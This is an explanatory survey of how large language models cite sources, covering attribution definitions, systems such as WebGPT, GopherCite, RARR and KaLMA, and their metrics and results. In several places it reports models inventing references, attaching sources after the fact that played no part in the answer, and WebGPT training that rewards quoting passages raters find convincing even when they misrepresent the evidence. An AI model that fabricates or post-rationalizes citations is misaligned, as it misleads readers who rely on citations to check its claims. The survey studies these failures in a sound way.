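# Citation generation and knowledge attribution in large language models: whether models cite faithfully and admit when their knowledge is missing

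## What it means for a language model to cite a source

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and many products that use them attach sources to their answers, such as a web link, a quotation from a contract or a database record. Researchers call this attribution, which means linking a generated statement to a source for it. A citation is the visible mark of that link. It is meant to let a reader check an answer without redoing the research, but it can fail to do so in several different ways.

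Suppose someone asks an assistant where the painter Artemisia Gentileschi grew up, who taught her, when she joined the artists' academy in Florence and when she died. Software hands the model a few web pages, and the model writes this (invented) answer:

> Artemisia Gentileschi grew up in Rome (Hale and Rossi, *The Painters' Quarter*, 1987). Her father Orazio taught her to paint (museum page on Orazio Gentileschi). She joined the Florentine academy in 1616 (encyclopedia entry on Artemisia Gentileschi). She died in Naples, probably in 1656.

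All four sentences may well be true. But Hale and Rossi never wrote such a book. The museum page is real, but it lists Orazio's altarpieces and doesn't mention his daughter. The encyclopedia entry does give the year 1616, but the model had learned that date in training and would have written the same sentence without the entry. None of the pages mentions her death, so the last sentence came from somewhere else, and the answer doesn't indicate that.

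Each sentence fails a different one of four tests: whether the source exists, whether it supports the sentence, whether the model used it, and whether the model flags information missing from the sources.

A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) describes tests by Onweller and colleagues of deep research agents (systems that run many searches and write a long report), in which links stayed valid and on topic while accuracy against the cited page dropped sharply. The questions also differ in how they can be answered. A reader can check whether a source exists by searching for it, and whether it supports the claim by reading it with some care. The page doesn't show whether the model used the source, and only someone with all the sources the model received can find gaps.

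### Where the words come from

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "Artemisia Gentileschi grew up in", the token "Rome" gets a high probability and "Oslo" a low one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, where the upright bar means "given":

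P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model computes these probabilities from its weights, without looking anything up. The weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts a huge body of text well. They end up holding many of the facts in that text, which is called parametric knowledge ("parameters" is another word for weights). *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) measured this knowledge with closed-book questions, which the model answers without any documents, so a right answer has to come from the weights. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), researchers instead tried to limit this knowledge by training small models on anonymized text. On LAMA, a standard test of factual recall, a model with three billion parameters got 3.8% right, against 40.3% for a matching model trained on the ordinary text.

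A language model's parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights, has no readable record of where each fact came from. A model that answers from its weights therefore has no source to report, though it can easily write something that looks like one. Some researchers still try to get attribution from the weights alone. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers and counted 25 approaches of this kind, most of which only test what existing models already do, and 126 that bring in outside sources.

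Language models are usually given sources through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which combined the knowledge in a model's weights with a searchable store of text and showed that replacing the store updates the system's knowledge. Standard RAG does not cite anything, as Schreieder and colleagues point out; a developer has to add a mechanism for that. The model also still draws on what it learned in training. If it learned a date such as 1616 in training and a retrieved encyclopedia entry gives the same date, both make "1616" a likely token, and the finished sentence does not show which one led the model to write it.

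A language model can cite a fact in a knowledge graph much as it cites a paragraph of text. *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024) describes a knowledge graph as a database of facts in which the nodes are entities and the edges are relations between them. Each fact is a triple, such as "Artemisia Gentileschi, place of birth, Rome". Gaps are easier to see in a graph than in a set of web pages, because a triple for the date of death is either there or not. Some systems have the model mark a sentence [NA] when the graph lacks support for it. There is little research on citing graphs, though, and 96% of the studies in the survey by Schreieder and colleagues use text as the cited source.

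Researchers usually use entailment to decide whether a source supports a sentence. One text entails another if a person who read the first would conclude that the second is most likely true. This is looser than logical proof, and it runs in one direction. "She joined the Florentine academy in 1616" entails "She belonged to an academy in Florence", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first because it leaves out the year. A natural language inference (NLI) model is software that takes a passage and a sentence and returns a verdict or a score for whether the passage entails the sentence. This lets researchers check thousands of citations without hiring people to read them all.

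### A citation is predicted text

A language model writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by choosing each token to fit the ones before it. After an opening bracket at the end of a scholarly sentence, a surname is likely, then perhaps a second surname, a plausible title and a year. The result can be a reference to a work that doesn't exist. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, note that early versions of ChatGPT, which had no search, commonly produced broken links and made-up titles and authors.

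If the system supplies the sources, the model can cite a passage by writing only a short marker. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, recommends giving every passage an identifier, which the model includes in the marker. Ordinary code then finds the marker, looks up the identifier and displays the link. The model still predicts the identifier as text, which is why OpenAI's sample instructions tell it never to invent one. The sample code that reads the markers accepts any string of letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, so the developer's own lookup has to catch invented identifiers.

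Anthropic handles more of this in software. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, its system splits each document into sentences before the model reads it, the model outputs references in a fixed format, and a parser turns them into positions in the document along with the quoted words. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic compared the feature with plain prompting and described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. A valid pointer ensures that the cited sentence exists, but that sentence may have nothing to do with the claim. Anthropic also advises developers who extract data fields from a document to check that each value has at least one citation, because the interface does not guarantee it.

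For answers that draw on Google Search, Google's documentation says the links are returned separately from the text, as annotations that tie a range of characters to a web address. In its example, characters 0 to 56 of an answer about the Euro 2024 football final are linked to an Al Jazeera page, and the next sentence is linked to a UEFA page. Because software takes these links from a list of pages it has fetched, they are much harder to fabricate than typed-out references. Someone still has to read the UEFA page to judge whether it supports the sentence.

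### The first definition and the first systems

Before 2021, researchers checking whether generated text stuck to its sources each used their own instructions for human judges, which made their results hard to compare. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a common definition, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s, read at time t, is attributable to a set P of parts of some collection if an ordinary listener would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree to the sentence "According to P, s". The parts can be paragraphs on the web or pieces of a knowledge graph, and the system has to supply them along with the statement.

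Their example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. The paragraph never states his age, but the statement passes the test because a listener who does the subtraction will agree that, according to the paragraph, he was 25. "He was 25 years old" cannot be tested on its own because it does not specify who "he" is or what date it refers to. If the sentence comes from a conversation, the judge first has to fill in these details from the earlier turns.

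How much a reader may add to what a source says is less clear than the definition suggests. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader also needs to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and to assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. Two careful people could disagree about whether the source supports the statement, and any measurement of support reflects some of that disagreement.

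AIS is a test of support. How the system came to write the sentence plays no part in it.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) describes one of the first systems that learned to collect references. The researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to use a text-only web browser through commands such as searching, following a link, scrolling and quoting. When the model quoted a passage, the software saved it as a reference only if the words appeared on the open page. After browsing, the model received the question and its saved references, then wrote the answer.

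Nakano and colleagues had their model cite references to help its trainers at least as much as its users. Contractors compared about 21,500 pairs of answers to teach the system which answers people prefer, and judging whether a passage supports a claim is far easier than researching the claim from scratch. On questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", people preferred the best model's answers to the top-voted human answer 69% of the time, with citations removed to keep the comparison fair. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training rewards a model for picking passages that raters find convincing, even when those passages misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They also warn that citations make an answer look more authoritative, so people may rely on it more than they should.

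GopherCite followed in March 2022. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built it on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. It writes an answer, a document title and a quotation as one continuous string, with the answer first. With c for the documents that Google Search returned, the probability splits like this:

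P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c)

In the last factor, the model picks a quotation to go with an answer it has already written. The documents also appear in the previous factor, so they may well have shaped the answer, but the method doesn't require this. Menick and colleagues write that they make no attempt to guarantee that the evidence reflects the reason the model made the claim.

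The quotations are also predicted text. After supervised training, the largest model reproduced its source word for word only about 75% of the time. The researchers made the quotations exact by restricting the tokens inside them to verbatim text from the retrieved documents. Human raters judged the best versions' answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of short factual questions and 67% of a set from "Explain Like I'm Five".

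### Supported and still false

An answer can be supported by its quotation and still be false. Menick and colleagues ran GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported by their quotations. When raters instead compared the same answers, without the quotations, against lists of correct and incorrect replies, they judged only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted an article on the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

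The task is partly at fault. If no page on the web states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, a system that must quote has nothing to quote for the true answer. GopherCite did better on the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, which plenty of articles debunk. Sources can also be wrong, and Wallat and colleagues observe that a good citation then supports a false statement. An answer based on a bad page can pass all four questions and still mislead. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality out of their definition so that it could be measured separately.

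### Correctness and faithfulness

In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 75% of the papers speak of citing, 62% of attributing and 13% of quoting, and many use more than one of these terms. This variation is harmless, but papers also use "correctness" and "faithfulness" to mean different things, which makes their published scores hard to compare.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to write it. In their example, a model states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that sentence. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have had the answer in its weights and found a document to match, but the output is the same. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) use "correct" for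 an answer that is right and describe citations that do not support their claims as a gap in faithfulness. Citing the museum page that never mentions Artemisia is therefore a failure of correctness in Wallat and colleagues' terms, but a failure of faithfulness in Ding and colleagues' terms.

*ProvenAI* (2026) separates answer correctness, citation fidelity and resource influence. It measures influence by removing a document and checking whether the answer or its citations change. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), about an assistant for sustainable finance, follows Wallat's usage and splits faithful citation into existence, support and causality.

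| Paper | The answer is right | The source supports the sentence | The model used the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallat and colleagues | answer correctness | citation correctness | citation faithfulness (requires support too) |
| Ding and colleagues | correctness | faithfulness | no term |
| *ProvenAI* | answer correctness | citation fidelity (by document title) | resource influence |
| *Advancing ESG Intelligence* | no term | correctness, or support | causality, one part of faithfulness |

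Even terms in the same column can be measured differently. *ProvenAI* measures citation fidelity by comparing the titles of the cited documents with a list of expected titles, so a model can get full marks for citing an expected article even if that article contradicts the sentence it is cited for.

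## Getting a model to cite passages of text

Anyone building a system that cites its sources has to decide when those sources come in. Software can fetch them before the model writes, while it writes, or afterwards. The user can paste them into the prompt, or the model can name them from memory with no documents at hand. Schreieder and colleagues sorted the approaches in their survey along these lines:

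| Where the sources come from | What happens | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval before writing | Software searches, then the model writes from the results | 58% of the 126 approaches with outside sources |
| The user | The documents are already in the prompt | 20% |
| Retrieval after writing | The model writes, then software looks for support | 18% |
| Retrieval during writing | The model calls for a search when it needs one | 4% |
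| The weights | The model names a source it saw in training | 25 approaches, counted separately |

Retrieval before writing is ordinary RAG with a citation instruction added, which probably explains much of its popularity. Retrieval after writing can be used on text from any model. Schreieder and colleagues consider retrieval during writing promising but little studied. It avoids relying on a fixed set of passages that may lack something the answer needs.

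In 78% of the papers, researchers prompted a model to give citations, and in 45% they trained one to do so, so some papers used both methods. Some of the training rewards the model for good citations.

### The standard prompt

The usual prompt relies on short markers like the ones OpenAI recommends. It contains the labeled passages, instructions and a sample of the format. A short (invented) version looks like this:

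```
Answer the question using only the passages below.
End each sentence with the label of the passage that supports it.
If a sentence needs two passages, give both labels.
Use only labels that appear in the list.
Example of the format: The Danube flows into the Black Sea {P9}.
```

P1: Artemisia Gentileschi was born in Rome in 1593.
P2: Orazio Gentileschi taught his daughter Artemisia to paint.
P3: In 1616 Artemisia joined the artists' academy in Florence.

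Question: Where was Artemisia Gentileschi born, and how did
she become a painter?
```

A good answer would be:

> Artemisia Gentileschi was born in Rome in 1593 {P1}. Her father Orazio taught her to paint {P2}. She joined the artists' academy in Florence in 1616 {P3}.

Code then finds each marker by its braces, checks the label against the list and links the sentence to the passage. The developer also needs a rule for how much text a marker covers. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigned each marker to the nearest factual sentence before it. Under that rule, a single marker at the end of a paragraph leaves the earlier sentences uncited.

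Zhang and colleagues tested how well 14 models follow such instructions. They gave the models sections of four clinical guidelines, asked questions about heart disease and diabetes, and told them to put a citation marker after every claim. Eleven models cited a source for at least 92% of their factual sentences. The other three were small models: GPT-4.1 mini did so for 50%, GLM-4.7 Flash for 66% and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 75%. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 often added a summary without citations. A prompt is therefore usually enough to get a recent large model to put markers in the right places. The models did much worse at citing text that supported the sentence.

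### Adding sources to a finished answer

RARR, short for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision, finds sources for text that a model has already written and changes the text where the evidence disagrees. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built it from Google's PaLM model, a few worked examples and ordinary web search. One of their examples begins with a passage claiming that a sleeping person's nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes. The procedure runs as follows:

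1. The model turns the passage into questions, such as how often the nostrils switch.
2. Google Search returns five web pages for each question. Software cuts the pages into stretches of four sentences and keeps the most relevant one. Here it comes from an article that gives a figure of about two hours.
3. The model works out how the passage and the evidence would each answer the question, and compares them.
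4. If they disagree, the model edits the passage, changing as little as possible. "45 minutes" becomes "2 hours". Software rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or half the text.
5. Software picks up to five pieces of evidence that together best cover the questions, and presents them as the sources.

The wording of a search query can determine which evidence is found for a claim. One passage stated that California produces the most peaches. When Gao and colleagues used that sentence as the query, they found an article that agreed with it. When they used a neutral question generated by the model about which state produces the most peaches, they found a newer article that named South Carolina.

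An editor could get perfect attribution by replacing the whole answer with text copied from a web page. Gao and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the original survived:

preservation = max(1 − edits / length of the original, 0)

Here "edits" is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the old text into the new one. A 200-character passage with 20 such edits scores 0.9. If human raters judged that the revision changed the passage's intent, the score dropped to zero.

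RARR raised the share of fully supported sentences in PaLM's answers to factual questions from 35% to 43%, with a preservation score of 83%. An earlier editing system, EFEC, reached 48% support but kept the original intent in only 16% of passages, often because it cut a passage down to a single sentence. More than half of the sentences still lacked full support after RARR's edits, partly because RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence.

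Some of RARR's edits also made the text worse. It changed the original network of the television series *In the Heat of the Night* from NBC to MeTV because it had found a page advertising reruns. In another passage, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand. PaLM is several generations old, and a newer model might not confuse a rerun with a premiere. The Homer Simpson mistake has more to do with RARR's design, since it checks one piece of evidence at a time and doesn't recheck the reasoning that depended on the old fact.

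When RARR finds no disagreement between a sentence and a source, it leaves the sentence unchanged and cites the source, even though the source played no part in writing it. Producing an answer first and then attaching a source that appears to fit is called post-rationalization. The citation may still work well for a reader who only wants to check the claim.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

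*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) directly compares adding citations while generating text with adding them afterwards. Nearly all of its tests use Llama 3.1 8B. The fairest comparison is between its two plain retrieval systems, which differ mainly in when the model adds citations. Of the datasets, ALCE and LongBench-Cite contain questions, REASONS contains sentences from scientific papers, and FEVER contains factual claims to verify.

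| Test set | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| LongBench-Cite | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
| REASONS | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| FEVER | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

Coverage is the share of expected sources that appear in the answer. Correctness combines the share of citations that are right with the share of expected citations that the system found. Citing afterwards gave higher coverage on all four sets, though by only one point on REASONS. It gave lower correctness on three of the four, and also took longer on three of the four. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses, where a reader needs as many relevant sources as possible, and citing while writing for strict checks of individual claims.

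The paper's most striking figures come from a less even comparison. On ALCE, coverage was 75% for citing afterwards and 37% for citing while writing, but the more elaborate systems compared here differ in much more than when they cite. The measurements also have problems. Coverage, as defined, is hard to tell apart from recall, yet the two scores are often far apart. On ALCE, citing afterwards scored 88% for correctness without any retrieval and 34% with it, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that retrieval matters most. It is plausible that citing afterwards tends to give higher coverage, but the evidence comes from one small model and the result needs repeating.

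The two orders can also work together. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the models cited while writing, and many of their quotations supported only part of a claim. The researchers then had a language model search the same guideline sections for the missing evidence. The share of claims with full support rose from 37% to 85% for Claude Opus 5 and from 76% to 93% for GPT-5.4. The model that did the searching had also judged the original quotations, so these gains may be somewhat overstated. Even so, much of the evidence was in text that the models had already received, and a second pass to look for it takes little effort.

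### Choosing the evidence first

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, had the model choose its evidence before writing anything. The model copies out the useful phrases from the documents, and software finds each phrase in the original text and drops any it cannot locate. Next, the model sorts the phrases into groups, one for each planned sentence. For the question about Artemisia, "born in Rome" might form one group, and "taught his daughter" and "joined the artists' academy" another. The model then writes one sentence per group, looking for the sentence that maximizes

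P(next sentence | sentences so far, phrases in its group)

The phrases in the group become the citation, so every sentence has one. The researchers compared this with a standard prompt in the style of ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations, in which the model cites whole documents. They used Google's Gemini for both. For the human evaluation, they chose a version of their method that plans and writes in one step.

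For answers to questions, human raters found 94% of sentences fully supported, compared with 88% with the standard prompt. The cited text was about 45 times shorter, and checking an answer took 35 seconds instead of 59. For summaries of several documents, checking time fell from 47 seconds to 22, but the share of fully supported sentences also fell, from 89% to 80%.

Support was lower in summaries partly because raters had to check each sentence against a few phrases, which are less likely to support it than a whole document is. About 42% of the 109 sentences that failed had partial support, and the missing detail was usually in the same sentence as the chosen phrase or in one next to it. The model can pick up such details because it still sees the surrounding text when it writes, with the chosen phrases highlighted. Choosing evidence first therefore makes it likely that the evidence shaped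 the sentence, but other text can still influence it. This method is also slower than writing in one go because it needs several calls to the model, and a bad choice of phrases can spoil the later steps.

### Exact character spans

A developer can also leave the marker format to the company that runs the model, as with Anthropic's Citations feature, released in January 2025. In a sample request from Anthropic's documentation, the developer supplies a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", turns citations on and asks what color the grass and sky are. The first sentence takes up characters 0 to 19 of the document, and the second takes up 20 to 36. An application can use such positions to highlight the exact words cited for each part of the answer.

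The Decoder's *Anthropic adds source citations to Claude models* reported that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude's citation feature improved citation accuracy by about 15% and outperformed most systems developers had built themselves. In *Anthropic's new Citations API*, Simon Willison (2025) was interested in the feature as an addition to RAG, but warned that developers would have to do a fair amount of assembly to get value from it.

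In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) described the references as pointing to the sentences and passages that Claude "uses to generate responses". But a citation's position alone can't confirm that the model used the cited text.

### How much text to cite

Most systems cite large pieces of text. Schreieder and colleagues found that 43% of studies cite whole documents, 40% paragraphs, 12% sentences and 2% individual tokens, though the finer levels are growing faster. The timings by Slobodkin and colleagues show why a reader might want short citations, but the model may do better with longer ones.

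Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, tested this with four open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters. They gave each model a long document cut into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The document itself stayed the same, and only the size of the unit that the model could cite changed. Another model then scored each statement's citations for precision, the share of cited chunks with something relevant in them, and recall, which was 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. F1 combines the two:

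F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For fairness, the study compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. In 12 of 16 comparisons, chunks of four or eight sentences scored best, and in the other four, larger chunks did. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama model cited between 8 and 15 sentences, its F1 was 0.37 with single sentences and 0.67 with chunks of eight. Answer accuracy hardly changed with chunk size.

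One likely reason is that sentences depend on the sentences around them. In one test document, the name Alberic III appears in one sentence and the family relationship in a later one. A model working with single sentences cited the one with the name, which was not enough to support the claim. A paragraph would have contained both.

But the scoring also favors large chunks, because a chunk of eight sentences counts as relevant if any one of them is. Among statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences in total, those with eight-sentence chunks can only have cited one chunk, while those with single-sentence chunks cited about ten. These are probably different kinds of statement, and it is much easier to cite one large chunk correctly than ten single sentences. Wang and colleagues answer that their recall score doesn't have this bias and also usually peaked below the largest chunk size. This is good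 evidence against very large chunks, but it leaves open how much of the penalty for single sentences is real.

The best chunk size also depended on the task. The same 70-billion-parameter model did best with 16-sentence chunks when summarizing government reports and with four-sentence chunks when answering questions that combine facts from different articles. Choosing one size per task on half of the questions and applying it to the rest raised F1 by 16 to 30% over single sentences. Chunk size can also change which model looks better. In one comparison, the smallest Llama model beat both of the largest models with two-sentence chunks but lost to both with four-sentence chunks.

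While rating 200 statements themselves, Wang and colleagues had the impression that they often had to go back to the document for context when a chunk was only one or two sentences long, and that they spent their time looking for the relevant part when it was 16 or more. They did not measure how long people take to check chunks of different sizes. A paragraph seems a sensible default for most uses, perhaps with the key sentence highlighted.

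A quotation can be shorter than a sentence, and code can check that it is genuine by searching the source for the exact words. Zhang and colleagues asked models to include a quotation with every citation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78%. In most failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised telling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation included the dose and the purpose but not the starting week.

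Longer sentences failed more often because they contain more to support, and the larger Claude models wrote more of them than GPT-5.4 did. These Claude models also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length. When the researchers changed the prompt to require a quotation for every point in a claim, most models improved, though a gap remained. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers had generated the questions from the guidelines and knew that the guidelines contained the answers.

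### Citing from the weights

A model can cite reliably from memory only if training has linked facts to the names of their sources. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tried to teach a model this link in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024). They gave each document an identifier, trained an existing model further on documents with the identifiers inserted, and then trained it to answer questions and end each answer with the right identifier.

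The researchers tested the idea on 100,000 short documents about invented people, in which each fact appeared only once. One document states where Lora Johnston works, what Isaiah Brown studied and a few facts about two other people. Its identifier, "bro-goo-aus-joh", comes from their four surnames. The practice questions came from half of the documents and the test questions from the other half, so the model had read the documents it was tested on but had never practiced citing them. Software restricted its citations to identifiers that existed.

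The position of the identifier made a large difference. A single identifier at the start or end of a document worked poorly, perhaps because the model linked it to the whole document rather than to individual facts. When the identifier was repeated after every sentence, the model (TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters) named the right document for 47% of the test questions it had answered correctly. But the repetition made the training text about 80% longer and left the model worse at predicting ordinary English. A less disruptive method put the identifier only at the end and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before naming it. This also worked reasonably well, but it made answers longer.

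Training also had to include each document several times, with its sentences in a different order each time. When the facts were instead copied into other documents, the model's answers improved but its citations did not.

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved from invented biographies to Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers and new fictional documents that the models could not have seen. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters, using titles as identifiers. Repeating the title after each fact, which had worked on the biographies, barely helped. On questions about scientific papers, 2.5% of the larger model's citations were correct, compared with 2.4% when the title appeared only at the end of each chunk of text.

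Practice in using the titles did help. Other language models wrote the practice questions. Some named a document and asked about its contents, while others had answers that combined several documents and cited each one. Huang and colleagues call this active indexing. It added about seven times as much text as was in the original collection, and it raised the share of correct citations to 33% for scientific papers and from 2% to 24% for the new documents. These figures may be a little low, because the scoring accepted only one document per question even if another also supported the answer.

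Showing the model the same documents more often did not have this effect. In a separate test on the new documents, extra repetition raised the share of titles the model could name when given the full text from 27% to 75%, but its score for naming the source of its own answer fell from 8% to 6%. With active indexing, the two scores were 95% and 54%.

Models can also guess titles. Before any of this extra training on the documents, the larger Qwen model got 20% of its citations right on Wikipedia questions, probably because a Wikipedia title is often just the name of the thing in question. GPT-4.1 got 23% right on the same questions and none on web pages or scientific papers, although the researchers could not restrict it to real titles as they did with the Qwen models. Active indexing taught more than guessing, since about 40% of citations on the new documents were right even when many other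 titles looked like a better match for the answer. A correct title is still weaker evidence of where the model learned a fact than it was with the invented biographies, because the same fact may appear in many real documents.

Huang and colleagues found that models cited better from retrieved passages than from memory, unless the search results were poor. Systems that used both generally did best. Once trained, though, a model that cites from memory takes less computation to run, since the retrieval system had to process about 130 times as much input text for each question.

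## Getting a model to cite knowledge graphs and tables

Code can check more of a citation when the source is a structured record than when it is a passage, because each fact in a structured record can be identified individually. Wikidata, a free, volunteer-edited knowledge graph, gives every entity a number, such as Q212657 for Artemisia Gentileschi. A model can cite her birthplace by writing that number, the relation "place of birth" and the value "Rome", and code can determine definitively whether all three match a fact the model received. If someone has listed the facts that a good answer needs, code can also count how many the model cited.

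In *Towards Verifiable Generation*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2023) built a task around this idea, Knowledge-aware Language Model Attribution (KaLMA), and a test set for it. Given a question and a knowledge graph, a system writes an answer in which each sentence can cite zero or more facts from the graph. A sentence can also carry the [NA] mark if it needs a fact that the graph lacks.

### From a question to a cited answer

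One of the questions that Li and colleagues use asks how Orazio Gentileschi influenced his daughter's development as a painter. Their basic system would handle it in four steps:

1. **Find the names.** spaCy, a widely used language-processing library, picks out the names in the question and labels each by type. Here it should find Orazio and Artemisia, both people.
2. **Fetch the facts.** Software searches Wikidata for entities with those names and the right type, then collects every fact attached directly to each one. This is a one-hop subgraph, because it goes one link out from the entity. Orazio's place of death is one hop from Orazio but two from Artemisia, so the system gets it only because the question names him too.
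3. **Choose between namesakes.** Anne Hathaway is an American actress and also the wife of William Shakespeare. For each candidate, software counts how many of the neighboring values appear word for word in the question, and it keeps the candidate with the most. A question that mentions Shakespeare therefore points to his wife. A question that mentions none of the neighbors gives this method nothing to go on.
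4. **Write the answer.** Software turns the graph into plain text, so that "Q212657, place of birth, Q220" becomes "Artemisia Gentileschi, place of birth, Rome". The model receives these facts, the question, instructions and one example answer written by a person.

In the example answer, a citation looks like `[Q212657, father: Orazio Gentileschi]`. One pair of brackets can hold several facts about the same entity, and the scoring counts each fact as a separate citation.

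The instructions tell the model to answer from its own knowledge and use the supplied facts for annotation, which comes close to asking for post-rationalization. A high score on this task shows that the model can find the right record for a sentence, but gives very little evidence of where the sentence came from.

### Building the test questions

The test set, BioKaLMA, has 1,085 entries about people from 196 countries. Each entry comes with a "minimum knowledge set", meant to be the smallest set of facts needed to answer the question. These sets average 6.8 facts.

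Li and colleagues generated most of this automatically. They started from a human-written sentence about two related people and found both in Wikidata, checking that the graph linked them in the same way as the sentence did. An OpenAI language model then tagged the sentence with matching facts. In each of four further rounds, software chose one more fact about the pair and the model worked it into the paragraph. The software ranked the candidates like this:

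score = α × log(2N / n) + (1 − α) × softmax(1 / perplexity)

Here n is how many times the relation occurs in the dataset and N is the size of the dataset, so the first term favors unusual relations over common ones such as gender. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, so the second term favors facts that fit the paragraph. Softmax rescales the candidates' values so that they add up to 1, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Finally, the model wrote two questions that the finished paragraph would answer, a short general one and a more detailed specific one.

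One of these paragraphs began with the birth of the footballer Giovanni Simeone in Madrid, where his father Diego was playing for Atlético. Later rounds added both men's positions, another of Diego's clubs and his past COVID-19 infection. The questions ask about their football careers, but every fact in the paragraph is also on the list of needed facts, so an answer that omits the infection loses marks.

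### Scoring by exact match

Three of KaLMA's scores need no human judgment:

- correctness = citations that match a fact in the retrieved graph / all citations
- precision = citations that also match a needed fact / all citations
- recall = needed facts that the model cited / all needed facts

"Correctness" here means that the cited fact exists in the graph, whereas Wallat and colleagues use the word for support.

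Li and colleagues give an entry about the German brothers Oscar and Richard Hertwig. The specific question asks about their careers, their contributions to anatomy and biology, and their mentors and students. It has five needed facts:

| Entity | Relation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Hertwig (Q85907) | occupation | biologist |
| Richard Hertwig (Q85907) | doctoral student | Stanislaus von Prowazek |
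| Oscar Hertwig (Q68753) | doctoral advisor | Ernst Haeckel |
| Oscar Hertwig (Q68753) | student of | Ernst Haeckel |
| Oscar Hertwig (Q68753) | nominated for | Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine |

Suppose a model cites six facts: the first three in the table, Richard's employer, and both brothers' birthplaces. All six are in the graph it received, so correctness is 6/6, or 1. Precision is 3/6, or 0.5, and recall is 3/5, or 0.6. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55.

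Half of the citations lower the model's precision score, even though none of them is false. Richard's employer seems reasonable to mention in an answer about his career. The recall score is also harsh, because two of the needed facts about Oscar and Haeckel are nearly identical, and a model that cites only one of them loses a fifth of the possible score.

Human raters who checked 50 entries found the same weakness. They judged 84% of the listed facts necessary for the specific questions and 73% for the general ones. An answer that cited exactly the facts they judged necessary would therefore get a recall of only about 84% on the specific questions. The raters did not look for useful facts missing from the lists, so nobody knows how high precision could reasonably be.

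A citation can also match the graph but contradict the sentence it is attached to. In their instructions for building the dataset, Li and colleagues include a sample sentence that says Artemisia was born on July 8, 1593, but cites a Wikidata fact that gives the date as July 8, 1596. The citation would get full marks for correctness because that fact was in the graph. Li and colleagues use a separate alignment score to check whether a citation fits its sentence.

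### The 2023 results

The models that Li and colleagues tested are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest. These are the scores on the specific questions:

| Model | Correctness | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6 | 36.0 | 43.6 | 39.4 |
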